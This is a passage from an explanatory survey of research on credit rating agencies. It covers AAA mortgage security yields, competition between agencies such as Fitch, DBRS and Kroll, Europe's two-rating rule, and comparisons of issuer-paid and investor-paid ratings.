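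This much noise could hide a real link between AAA yields and later performance. Adelino tried to reduce it by separating fixed-rate from floating-rate securities. He also tried using only the part of the AAA spread that moved with the spreads on lower tranches of the same deal. The results stayed broadly the same, although fixed-rate AAA securities with higher yields had more downgrades by September 2008. He had no issue prices, so he assumed that each security sold at face value. Industry reports suggest that this was nearly always roughly correct.

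Liquidity could affect the finding on large issuers too. If their securities were easier to resell, buyers should have accepted lower yields on them, and the extra yield for default risk was probably larger than the measured difference. But the extra yield for default risk was smaller than the measured difference if large issuers had to pay more simply to sell so many securities.

### What a higher yield could pay for

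Suppose two AAA bonds each repay their principal after five years, and one yields 10 basis points more than the other. On $100 million, the difference is $100,000 a year, or $500,000 over the five years. Ignoring interest on that money, the extra yield compensates investors for an extra expected loss of 0.5 percent of the principal.

If the bonds can lose money only in a housing collapse, and the buyer puts the chance of one at 10 percent, then 10 basis points cover an extra loss of 5 percent in the collapse. The table compares that 5 percent with what AAA holders lost, assuming the lower-yielding bond loses nothing. The CDO figure is rough and based on Cordell and colleagues' estimate.

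| Higher-yielding bond | Loss in the collapse | Highest chance of collapse that 10 basis points cover | Extra yield needed if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AAA mortgage security | 2.3% | 22% | 5 basis points |
| AAA tranches of CDOs built from mortgage securities | 57% | 0.9% | 114 basis points |

An extra 10 basis points of yield would have given a buyer reasonable cover against losses on an ordinary AAA mortgage security, but almost none on a CDO.

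Even these figures may be too low, because a loss hurts more when an investor's other assets are also falling. In a paper that Adelino cites, Coval and colleagues compared senior structured securities with corporate bonds of the same rating. They argued that investors had priced the chance of default but ignored that these securities would default only in the worst times.

Investors can also rank securities correctly and still pay too much for all of them. In Adelino's sample, the average spread fell from 197 basis points in 2003 to 119 in 2006, the lowest of any year, but the 2006 securities turned out worst. By September 2008 the agencies had downgraded 61.5 percent of them, compared with 6.9 percent of the 2003 securities. Adelino notes that a different mix of securities or general market conditions could explain the lower spreads.

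### Why buyers accepted the ratings

Some investors had good reason to buy a security even if they doubted its rating. From 2002, AAA and AA mortgage securities held by American banks had a risk weight of 20 percent, the same as debt issued by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. With a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital to hold $100 million of either. A bank that switched from Fannie Mae's debt to a higher-yielding AAA mortgage security earned more without needing more capital, even if the yield was higher because the security was riskier.

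Insurers behaved as though such rules mattered. According to *Final Demand for Structured Finance Securities*, highly rated structured securities yielded more than other bonds with similar ratings because their losses were likely to come when the whole economy was doing badly, a risk that capital requirements ignored. Life insurers with unrealized losses from low interest rates in the early 2000s increased their holdings of these securities. This is better evidence of motive than yields alone because it links the purchases to the insurers' need for capital.

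A fund manager could face similar pressure without any capital rule. Suppose a $1 billion fund may hold only AAA bonds, and its clients compare its returns with an index of AAA bonds. If the manager avoids suspicious bonds and gives up 10 basis points of return, the fund earns $1 million a year less than a rival of the same size that buys them. The cautious manager looks worse every year until the collapse, which may come after the clients have left. After the collapse, the rival can point out that other AAA funds lost money too.

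AAA buyers also had little to gain from investigating. Adelino adapts an economic model in which studying a deal has a fixed cost. In an invented example, a $1 billion deal has a 12 percent cushion below its AAA tranche. A sound pool of loans loses 4 percent in normal times and 10 percent in a collapse, while a weak pool loses 8 and 14 percent. The chance of a collapse is 5 percent.

The AAA holders lose nothing on the sound pool. On the weak pool they lose $20 million in a collapse, an expected loss of $1 million. The junior holders expect to lose $43 million on the sound pool and $82 million on the weak one. The difference between the pools is worth $50,000 to an investor with a twentieth of the AAA tranche and almost $2 million to an investor with a twentieth of the junior tranches. If a proper study of the loans costs $200,000, only the junior investor will pay for it. Adelino adds that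 the argument is weaker if investors particularly fear losses in a collapse. But the argument fits his finding that AAA yields predicted downgrades in the largest quarter of deals, where an investor could buy enough to make research worthwhile.

The known buyers of AAA securities were a mixed group. Bank-sponsored vehicles that borrowed short-term to buy longer-term assets held almost only AAA securities (about 94 percent of holdings for the vehicles sponsored by American banks). Adelino cites a press account that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought up to $424 billion of subprime securities from 2004 to 2006, after the government raised their targets for financing affordable housing. These two companies specialized in mortgages, so lack of expertise poorly explains their purchases, although Adelino suggests that AAA buyers were less informed than others.

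Specialist mortgage funds and CDOs bought the lower tranches. CDO arrangers may well have understood the risks, but they had a reason to choose riskier bonds. A BBB bond with an unusually high yield brought in more income than other BBB bonds and counted the same towards the CDO's own rating. This may help explain why the securities inside CDOs did so badly in Faltin-Traeger and Mayer's comparison.

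## Natural experiments: what happened to ratings when competitors entered

Bond prices show what investors thought of ratings, but not how an agency responds to a new competitor. Economists have studied that response by tracking ratings in markets that a new agency entered.

Moody's had an obvious interest in keeping rivals out, and its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the SEC in 2002 that new agencies had historically attracted issuers by offering higher ratings than established ones (quoted in Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips 2012, *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*). Congress took the opposite view in 2006, when it clarified how new agencies could become NRSROs. The economic models allow for either outcome, because a new rival gives issuers more ratings to choose from and changes how much future profit an agency has to protect.

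### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Fitch dates from 1913 but stayed small until new managers brought in fresh capital in 1989. It merged with IBCA, a specialist in rating financial institutions, in 1997 and bought two more agencies in 2000. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011).

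Fitch's growth varied by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share of ratings rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate and from 8 to 28 percent in construction. In the industry group that includes airlines, trucking and pipelines, it rose only from 12 to 15 percent. If competition affects ratings, S&P and Moody's should have changed their ratings more in real estate than in trucking.

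Becker and Milbourn therefore measure competition by Fitch's share of the bond ratings the three agencies issued in each industry and year, using about 1.1 million ratings. They then examine how only S&P's and Moody's ratings behaved. Most of their comparisons control for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year.

Corporate bonds suit this test because issuers have little opportunity to shop for ratings. S&P and Moody's rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company that adds a rating from Fitch still can't suppress a bad one from S&P or Moody's. If competition from Fitch raised S&P's and Moody's ratings, those two agencies must have changed their standards.

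Becker and Milbourn found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), company ratings were 0.19 notches higher on average, equivalent to one company in five being rated a notch higher. When they followed the same companies over time and controlled for changes in size, profits and debt, the effect fell to the equivalent of one company in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, it was equivalent to about one bond in 17. The effect was stronger for companies with more debt, which gain the most from a good rating.

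Ratings also became a poorer guide to yields. Becker and Milbourn studied about 111,000 bond trades by insurance companies. The yield difference associated with each rating notch was about a third smaller in industries where Fitch's share was 31 percent (the 75th percentile) than in those where it was 13 percent (the 25th percentile). In the half of trades with less competition, as measured by Fitch's share, ratings explained 14.1 percent of the variation in yields that other factors had left unexplained, compared with 8.1 percent in the half with more.

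The last test was whether ratings predicted default three years later. The table shows how many times as likely a company with the lower rating was to default as one with the higher rating.

| Fitch's share of ratings | Speculative grade compared with investment grade | B-plus compared with BBB |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 7.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Median | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 75th percentile | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

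These figures suggest severe damage, but they come from fewer than 200 defaults and don't control for year or industry. Fitch's share was higher in the later years, so part of the contrast may be a difference between earlier and later defaults. When Becker and Milbourn controlled for year, industry and each company's accounts, the link between rating and default still weakened by almost two thirds as Fitch's share rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile. When they averaged the data for each industry and year, it weakened by only 14 percent.

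### Whether Fitch caused the change

Fitch chose where to expand, so something else could have both attracted Fitch and changed the ratings. Becker and Milbourn test several possibilities.

A preference by Fitch for bonds that already had high ratings can't explain the result, because within an industry and year, S&P and Moody's gave slightly lower ratings to the bonds that Fitch also rated. Becker and Milbourn also checked whether Fitch grew fastest in booming industries. They ran 25 tests of whether its market share was related to an industry's debt, profits or number of ratings, and only one was even weakly significant, which is fewer than would be expected by chance.

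Fitch may also have gained more market share in industries where defaults were hard to predict. Ratings would then be less accurate in those industries even if S&P and Moody's were as careful as ever. However, company accounts predicted default about equally well whether Fitch's share was high or low.

Becker and Milbourn also replaced Fitch's actual share in each industry with a prediction based only on its 1995 share, assuming that it moved in a straight line from there to 35.5 percent in 2006. Fitch's share would grow by 2.5 points a year in an industry where it started at 8 percent, but by only half a point where it started at 30 percent. Events after 1995 can't influence this prediction. The estimated effect on ratings was larger than before, at roughly one notch for half of all bonds, but one version of the test was not statistically significant. Becker and Milbourn advise against using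 this method to judge the size of the effect. The results would also be misleading if ratings rose for some other reason in the industries where Fitch was weak in 1995.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition, Fitch's share, but corrected for unobserved industry characteristics that might affect both that share and the ratings. After this correction they found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings, and they concluded that competition does not lead to rating inflation. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for lasting differences between broad industries, so their finding of higher ratings seems to depend on exactly how one controls for industry. It is too uncertain to serve as evidence that competition inflates corporate ratings.

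The findings on yields and defaults may still hold. They concern how well ratings separate safe companies from risky ones, and an agency can get worse at that without raising its average rating. But they are harder to interpret without the first result. S&P and Moody's might have neglected certain industries for years, making it easier for Fitch to win business there. Poor ratings would then have caused the competition. Becker and Milbourn reject this partly because neglect would not explain why ratings were higher, an argument that fails if ratings were not higher.

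Other evidence from corporate bonds favours the agencies too. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) describes a test by Covitz and Harrison (2003) of about 2,000 rating changes by S&P and Moody's between 1997 and 2002. If an agency delays a downgrade to please a client, investors who notice the client's troubles will sell its bonds before the downgrade comes. Covitz and Harrison looked for such early selling where the temptation to delay was greatest, among large issuers and bonds about to lose investment grade. Investors anticipated those downgrades less than others, which suggests that the agencies had not delayed them.

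Bae, Driss and Roberts review this literature and consider the question open for corporate bonds, with results on both sides. For structured products, they find that competition is strongly associated with ratings that are too high.

S&P and Moody's seem to have reacted in opposite ways to different rivals when rating government bonds. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments around the world from 2000 to 2016. In that period, the two agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch's share rose, but lower ones after a rise in the share of DBRS, a Canadian agency that appeared relatively lenient. They may have been trying to match Fitch but to distinguish themselves from DBRS.

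### A stricter entrant in insurance

S&P was the newcomer in the market for insurer ratings. For decades A.M. Best was the only agency that rated the financial strength of American insurers, meaning their ability to pay claims. S&P entered in the late 1980s. In 1992 it had full ratings on 25 property-liability insurers, which cover risks such as fire and car accidents, and by the end of the 1990s it had more than 250.

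Doherty and colleagues found that S&P was stricter than A.M. Best. They used public financial data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year, and S&P required a lower chance for a similar rating. S&P's ratings would also look strict if mainly strong insurers had applied, so a second test separated the effect of its standards from the effect of which insurers applied. S&P did have higher standards, but the better insurers within each A.M. Best grade also tended to seek a second rating.

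The insurers paid for these ratings and decided whether to request them, so payment by the rated company does not always push a new agency towards leniency. Doherty and colleagues explain the strictness with a model in which buyers want precise information and know how demanding each agency is.

Suppose A.M. Best gives an A to every insurer whose chance of failing within a year is between 0.2 and 1.0 percent, and insurers are spread evenly over this range. A buyer who knows only the grade will assume the average, 0.6 percent, so an insurer with a 0.3 percent chance of failing looks twice as risky as it is. If S&P gives its own A only to insurers below 0.5 percent, this insurer joins a group with an average of 0.35 percent and can charge more for its policies, so it will gladly pay S&P for the rating. If S&P instead gave an A to every insurer that already had one from A.M. Best, buyers would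 learn nothing from the new grade, and none of these insurers would pay for it.

The insurance market met the model's conditions fairly well. Companies that buy insurance usually insist on a highly rated insurer, and many brokers won't recommend one that A.M. Best rates below A-minus. A generous S&P rating would not help an insurer just under that line, because the brokers looked at A.M. Best's rating. The insurer also could not easily replace A.M. Best, which in 2000 still covered 94.7 percent of insurers, compared with S&P's 27.5 percent. S&P was selling an additional rating, which had to be worth something to insurers that already had a good one from A.M. Best.

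S&P also arrived with a long record in rating bonds, so buyers had reason to take its stricter grades seriously. An unknown agency with equally high standards might have found few clients. A.M. Best responded to the competition by disclosing more information, according to Doherty and colleagues, so in this case its ratings became more useful too.

### When a lenient rating finds buyers

A strict agency appeals to strong companies that want to stand out from others with the same grade, while issuers that need to meet a rating threshold are drawn to a lenient agency and will pay for its rating even if it gives investors no new information.

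The rules of a bond index show how this can work. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers, whose indexes many investors used to separate investment-grade bonds from junk, classified each bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings. It then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings, so a Fitch rating could raise a bond's classification but never lower it. For example, a bond rated BBB-minus by one of the first two agencies and BB-plus, one notch below investment grade, by the other was junk under the old rule. Under the new rule, a Fitch rating of BBB-minus or higher made it investment grade, while a lower one left it as junk. If S&P and Moody's agreed, Fitch's rating made no difference.

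Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann examined why companies obtained additional ratings. They found that these ratings seemed to matter mainly for regulatory purposes and added little information about default risk. When S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, Fitch's rating acted as the tiebreaker.

However, Bongaerts and colleagues did not take this as evidence of shopping. Becker and Milbourn report that an earlier version of the Bongaerts study found that Fitch gave higher ratings on average, but not particularly at the boundary of investment grade. Investors also did not accept lower yields when Fitch's new rating was the higher one. A rule can therefore create demand for a third opinion without the third agency lowering its standards to meet it.

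The certification of DBRS shows more clearly how investment rules affect the value of a rating. In 2003 the SEC made DBRS an NRSRO, so its ratings began to count under those rules. This did not change the risk of the companies DBRS had already rated. Yet Kisgen and Strahan (2010), as summarised by Bae, Driss and Roberts, found that borrowing costs fell for companies that DBRS rated higher than S&P and Moody's did, especially near the boundary of investment grade. Companies whose DBRS rating was the same or lower saw no change. This is what one would expect if investors valued the higher ratings for the purchases they permitted. If investors had simply come to trust DBRS more, its lower ratings should also have affected borrowing costs.

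Issuers had a reason to prefer whichever recognised agency was most generous. *Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market* (van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink, 2022) cites a 2019 study by Bae and co-authors, which examined Canadian corporate bonds between 1996 and 2012. The study found that DBRS's ratings became more favourable and less informative when S&P's share of that market rose. It argues that the risk to its reputation does little to restrain a small agency, because the agency needs business immediately and has less to lose in the future.

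S&P's position in insurance differed from DBRS's in Canada in most of these respects. Its insurance clients wanted to prove their strength to attentive buyers, and it had a valuable reputation to protect. Structured finance has none of these safeguards, because the arranger can leave out any agency that won't give the rating it needs. S&P and Moody's rate corporate bonds without an invitation, but they can't do the same for structured deals because the arranger controls the information they would need.

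### New agencies in mortgage securities after 2008

After the crisis, American and European regulators encouraged new agencies to compete with the big three. This worked in mortgage securities. According to van Breemen and colleagues, DBRS rated about 32 percent of American mortgage-backed securities in the first half of 2020, and Kroll, a newer American agency, rated 52 percent. (All agencies' shares total more than 100 percent because most securities have several ratings.) Kroll's share of all American ratings was only 0.7 percent, so its success was concentrated in the kind of product where the earlier trouble had occurred.

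Flynn and Ghent (2018) studied the newer agencies' ratings of commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) from 2009 to 2014. According to a summary by van Breemen and colleagues, smaller agencies gave higher ratings than larger ones, often by several notches. The difference was greatest for interest-only tranches, whose holders receive a share of the interest but no repayment of principal. Flynn and Ghent concluded that the small agencies used inflated ratings to win business from the larger ones.

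A gap of several notches is much larger than anything Becker and Milbourn found in corporate bonds. But a higher rating is not necessarily wrong. The big agencies had good reason to be cautious after 2008, and may have been too cautious about some securities. Later defaults and losses would be a better test of the ratings' accuracy than the rival agency's opinion.

Van Breemen and colleagues studied 4,190 tranches of RMBS sold in the United States and the European Union between early 2017 and the autumn of 2020. They compared the ratings that different agencies gave to the same tranche, so differences in loan quality could not affect the comparison. They then checked whether the gap between two agencies' ratings changed as their market shares did.

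The results differed between pairs of agencies. When Moody's gained share, Kroll's ratings became more generous relative to Moody's, as one would expect from a small agency under competitive pressure. Between Moody's and DBRS, whichever agency was gaining share tended to give the higher rating. Small agencies, particularly Kroll, were also more lenient towards large issuers, who could bring them more deals.

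Van Breemen and colleagues conclude that agencies adjust their ratings to competition and use them to expand their business. But the pattern between Moody's and DBRS has another possible explanation that doesn't involve catering. If arrangers prefer the more generous agency, that agency will gain share even if it never changes its standards. Generous ratings and new business would still go together, but market share would be a result of the ratings and couldn't explain them.

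Comparing two ratings of the same tranche also misses the cases where shopping matters most, because an arranger who rejected an agency's opinion would not have published it. The evidence is not unanimous, either. Van Breemen and colleagues note that Morkoetter and co-authors (2017) found no sign that agencies gave tranches biased ratings to gain market share.

### Europe's two-rating rule

The European Union adopted a more direct remedy in 2013. Issuers of structured products must now obtain and disclose at least two ratings, and agencies must submit their ratings to the European Securities and Markets Authority, which publishes them. Requiring a second rating should make a bad opinion harder to hide, but an arranger can still approach three agencies and publish the best two ratings.

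Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, examined whether investors stopped worrying about the two practices. They compared European tranches issued before 2008 with those issued after 2013, using a sample of 12,469 tranches issued between 1998 and 2018. They took a higher spread on tranches with fewer ratings as a sign that investors feared shopping, and a higher spread on tranches whose ratings agreed as a sign that investors feared catering. They reasoned that agencies trying to please the same issuer would give the same grade.

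The table converts their estimates into percentage differences in the spread at issue, after allowing for the rating and other features of the tranche.

| Comparison | 1998–2007 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more ratings, compared with one | 19% lower | No clear difference |
| Three ratings, compared with two | 22% lower | 26% lower |
| Ratings agree, compared with ratings that differ | 19% higher | No clear difference |

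Karimov and colleagues conclude that investors no longer see catering as a risk, while signs of shopping remain. A third rating still lowers the spread, perhaps because an issuer that shows only two ratings might be hiding a worse one. AAA tranches with a single rating also still paid more after 2013 than other AAA tranches. Owlett and Yu (2016) studied 622 tranches of American CDOs and also found that shopping persisted while signs of catering faded.

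But the evidence on catering is weak. Agencies with similar methods will often agree even when they aren't trying to please the issuer. When Karimov and colleagues matched tranches with similar features, the extra yield on tranches whose ratings agreed was not statistically significant in either period, so there may have been no penalty before 2008 for the reforms to remove. Ratings agreed less often afterwards, in about 75 percent of cases compared with 85 percent during the boom, which fits the idea that agencies had become more independent.

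The third rating's effect also has explanations that don't involve rating shopping. Another opinion reduces uncertainty even if no issuer hides a rating, and some buyers may require three ratings. Yields also reflect only what investors feared. If investors became complacent again after the reforms, the warning signs would disappear from yields even if the practices continued.

It is also hard to tell how far issuers obeyed the two-rating rule. About a fifth of the sample's tranches from after 2013 had only one recorded rating. Some may have broken the rule, which national authorities enforce unevenly. But the data cover only S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so a tranche rated by Moody's and DBRS, for example, would comply but appear to have only one rating. Karimov and colleagues leave open whether the reforms or the general shock of the crisis changed investors' behaviour.

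### S&P's return to commercial mortgage securities

The agencies had always maintained that a careless agency would suffer from losing its reputation. S&P's experience with CMBS let economists see what happened when an agency lost trust. In 2011 S&P withdrew its ratings from a new commercial mortgage deal shortly before the sale was due to close, and it then lost business in that market. In January 2015 it settled with the SEC over its 2011 ratings of such securities.

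Baghai and Becker (2020) studied how S&P recovered after losing clients. Van Breemen and colleagues summarise the study as finding that an agency can regain market share after damage to its reputation by issuing inflated ratings. If reputation worked as the agencies described, S&P would have needed a period of especially careful ratings to win clients back. Van Breemen and colleagues add that investors in structured products seem to forgive agencies rather easily.

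An agency that can recover this way has less to fear from being caught. In the earlier invented example of the $400,000 fee, inflating the rating would be profitable if the agency won back half of the lost income within a few years. If more lenient ratings are also the quickest way to recover, losing investors' trust gives the agency another reason to please issuers.

The episode is a less clear test of whether investors punish inflated ratings. Withdrawing a rating at the last moment disrupts a sale and embarrasses the banks behind it. Those banks decide which agency to hire next, so they may have dropped S&P because it had become unreliable for them rather than because investors doubted its accuracy. An agency can regain issuers' confidence by being accommodating, but it would need years of accurate ratings to regain investors' confidence.

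## Investor-paid ratings compared with issuer-paid ratings

Most of the agencies in these entry studies charged the issuers they rated, so the studies provide little evidence of how issuer payment itself affects ratings. To study that effect, economists have examined the 1970s, when Moody's and S&P started charging issuers, and compared today's large agencies with the few that investors still pay.

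### S&P's ratings before and after July 1974

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this four-year gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

Borrowers' finances were also changing around the time of S&P's switch, so comparing only its own ratings before and after would be misleading. Jiang and colleagues therefore used Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark. They compared the gap between the two agencies' ratings on bonds issued before July 1974 with the gap on bonds issued afterwards, a method called difference-in-differences. In the invented example below, one point is one rating category, and a higher score is a better rating.

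| | Bonds issued before the switch | Bonds issued after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's average | 6.2 | 5.9 | −0.3 |
| S&P's average | 6.0 | 5.9 | −0.1 |
| Moody's minus S&P | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

S&P became 0.2 points more generous relative to Moody's, even though its own average rating fell by 0.1. Moody's average fell by 0.3 over the same period, which suggests that the borrowers had become weaker.

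Before S&P switched from investor-paid to issuer-paid ratings, Moody's rated the same bond higher than S&P did. Afterwards the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about 20 percent of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The higher ratings lowered yields by roughly 10 basis points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a typical bond issue of about $51 million.

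The comparison is valid only if the gap would have stayed the same had S&P gone on charging investors. Some other change at one of the agencies in 1974, such as a new method at S&P or stricter standards at Moody's, could also explain why the gap changed. However, a general change at S&P should have raised all its ratings. In the version published in 2012, Jiang and colleagues report that S&P assigned higher ratings only to bonds with higher expected fees, where it had more to earn, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain.

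A fifth of a rating category is small compared with the later errors in structured finance, but these issuers probably had less power over the agencies than the arrangers of mortgage deals, who could keep a poor rating from being published.

### Inflated ratings or better-informed ones

The rise could also have occurred because an issuer with a contract has a reason to give the agency private information, some of which may justify a higher rating. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, tested this explanation by looking at what happened after Moody's and S&P each began charging issuers.

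Companies that issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically went on to earn higher profits. Differences between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings were also associated with narrower bid-ask spreads, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a bond. Dealers usually narrow this gap when they worry less that a customer knows something they don't. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of investor-paid agencies. Bonsall concludes that the higher ratings Jiang and colleagues found were more informative.

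An agency's ratings can be biased and still be more accurate than those of an unbiased agency. If an agency's ratings have an average bias of b notches and a random error with a standard deviation of s notches, their average squared error is b² + s². Suppose an investor-paid agency has no bias and an s of 1, so its average squared error is 1. An issuer-paid agency has private information that reduces s to 0.8, but its ratings are 0.2 notches too high on average. Its average squared error is lower, at 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. This advantage disappears once the bias reaches 0.6 notches.

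Both studies could therefore be right, since Jiang and colleagues measured the level of ratings, while Bonsall measured how well ratings predicted later outcomes. But private information alone doesn't easily explain why only some ratings rose. Such information may matter more for weak borrowers, whose prospects are harder to judge, yet some of it should have been bad news. Issuers may have shared mostly good news, or S&P may have been reluctant to act on bad news.

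### Speed, stability and accuracy

Today's investor-paid agencies are much smaller than Moody's or S&P and tend to rate differently. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which sells its ratings to subscribers. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to reflect default risk.

Rating agencies are slow to change ratings partly by choice. Suppose a company has a bad quarter, and one agency downgrades it from BBB to BB while another waits. If the company recovers and the first agency reverses the downgrade six months later, some funds may have been forced to sell a sound bond at a poor price. If the company fails, the slower agency has left investors without a warning. Cornaggia and Cornaggia allowed for Moody's dislike of frequent changes and found that its ratings still lagged behind those of Rapid Ratings.

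Rapid Ratings had the better accuracy ratio, which measures how well an agency ranks companies by risk. The calculation pairs each company that defaulted with each one that survived and counts how often the agency gave the defaulter the worse rating. For example, if two of ten companies default and an agency had ranked them worst and third worst, it ranked 15 of the 16 pairs correctly. Its accuracy ratio is 2 × 15/16 − 1, or about 0.88. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average.

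An accuracy ratio doesn't measure general inflation, however, because raising every rating by one notch wouldn't change their order. Cornaggia and Cornaggia's result therefore shows that Rapid Ratings was better than Moody's at telling risky companies from safe ones, but not whether Moody's ratings were too high overall. The result also comes from one pair of agencies, which differ in more than who pays them.

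A broader comparison suggests that the results depend a good deal on which agencies are compared. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, an American agency that built its business on investor subscriptions. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and similarly or less accurate. Qin and Zhou conclude that neither payment model produces stricter or more accurate ratings.

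Investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies did change their ratings differently. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but was more likely to reverse itself. The three issuer-paid agencies changed their ratings in similar ways. Markets reacted more strongly to their changes than to Egan-Jones's, though this doesn't prove that their changes were more informative. An agency that makes fewer changes will tend to make bigger ones, and investment rules may force some investors to respond.

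Investors and issuers may want different things from a rating. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* presents a model in which investors pay for ratings that reveal as much as possible about a company's underlying condition, because they can trade on that information. Companies pay for ratings that also reflect how hard their managers are working, which gives the managers a stronger incentive through the share price. A subscriber who trades every week can use early warnings even if they are often false, whereas an issuer would rather avoid false alarms.

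### S&P after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies

An investor-paid agency may also affect the ratings of its issuer-paid competitors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it, and found that they responded more to changes in credit risk afterwards. According to the CFA Institute's digest of the paper (2014), the market also reacted more to S&P's rating changes.

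Becker and Milbourn had found, by contrast, that S&P's and Moody's ratings became a poorer guide to yields and defaults as Fitch grew. Fitch competed for fees from the same issuers, so S&P could respond with more lenient ratings. Egan-Jones sold its ratings to investors instead, and an early downgrade from Egan-Jones would make a lenient S&P rating look worse.

S&P may also have had better information. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, and companies reversed some of their earlier efforts to make profits look better. The effect on disclosure was larger where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings and where managers had more reason to hide bad news. Coverage by S&P had no such effect. If companies became more open, S&P's ratings could have improved without any change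 in its incentives. A simpler explanation is also possible. Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that investors were starting to worry about, and S&P may have been watching them more closely for the same reason.

Some economists, including Badoer, Demiroglu and James in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, measure rating quality by the gap between S&P's rating and Egan-Jones's. The three acknowledge that the gap may come from differences between the agencies' models. James discloses that he was a paid expert for S&P in lawsuits over structured products, and says this did not affect the research. Qin and Zhou found that S&P was the stricter and more accurate of the two agencies, which is a good reason not to treat the gap as rating inflation.

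The studies measured different things, and a dash marks what their published summaries leave out.

| Study | Level of ratings | Accuracy | Timeliness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | S&P's rose after it began charging issuers | – | – | – |
| Bonsall | Issuer-paid ratings more optimistic | Issuer-paid agencies improved | Issuer-paid agencies improved | – |
| Cornaggia and Cornaggia | – | Rapid Ratings better | Rapid Ratings faster | Moody's steadier |
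| Xia | – | – | S&P more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones's entry | – |
| Qin and Zhou | S&P stricter than Egan-Jones, Fitch more lenient | S&P better than Egan-Jones, Fitch similar or worse | Egan-Jones updated more often | Egan-Jones reversed itself more often |

### Free-riding and thin coverage

Investor-paid ratings have remained a small part of the market. According to Bush, issuers paid for 99 percent of outstanding NRSRO ratings in 2011 and supplied about 90 percent of the industry's revenue.

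Free-riding is the usual explanation. Suppose it costs an agency $60,000 a year to follow a company, and ten funds would each pay $10,000 for the rating. The $100,000 total would more than cover the cost. But if five of the funds wait for the rating to leak instead of paying, the agency collects only $50,000 and drops the company. Coverage of well-known companies with many bondholders can survive some free-riding, but small companies may lose theirs.

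*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models a market in which investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings than issuer-paid ones but still can't dominate, partly because other investors use their ratings without paying. In the model, investor-paid ratings are even a loss to society, since two agencies pay to produce much the same information. Xia's results suggest a benefit that could offset this loss. If Egan-Jones makes S&P more alert, everyone who uses S&P's ratings gains, including investors who have never paid Egan-Jones. But Egan-Jones earns nothing from that gain, so the market would probably still have too few agencies like it.

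Subscriptions keep some value despite free-riding. Egan-Jones's *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, a list of research that the company selected, includes a study of insurance firms from 1997 to 2007. The study found that Egan-Jones changed its ratings before S&P and Fitch did, and that returns stayed poor for thirty days after Egan-Jones downgraded an insurer. A subscriber could therefore benefit by acting promptly on a downgrade.

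China has moved partway towards investor-paid ratings after scandals over inflated bond ratings. Caixin Global's *China's Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025) reports that regulators stopped requiring ratings on bonds issued through exchanges and let companies keep some ratings private. The share of new bonds without a rating then rose sharply, evidently because many issuers had wanted ratings mainly to meet the requirement. Among the issuers that still had ratings, over 90 percent were rated AA or above, so the top grades did little to distinguish them.

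### Access to private information

An agency paid by investors may also have less information. Chin notes in *Accounting Quality and Credit Ratings' Ability to Predict Default* that Egan-Jones relied only on public information, while S&P also obtained private information from issuers. *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud* (2025), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argues that this access helps issuer-paid agencies foresee fraud. Its example is Parmalat, an Italian food company, where it says the agencies saw problems that many analysts had missed.

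Egan-Jones, however, made its name by warning about Enron and WorldCom, two American companies that collapsed in the early 2000s, according to PEI Events' company profile, *Egan-Jones*. Individual successes are weak evidence either way, because any agency that rates thousands of companies will have some to advertise.

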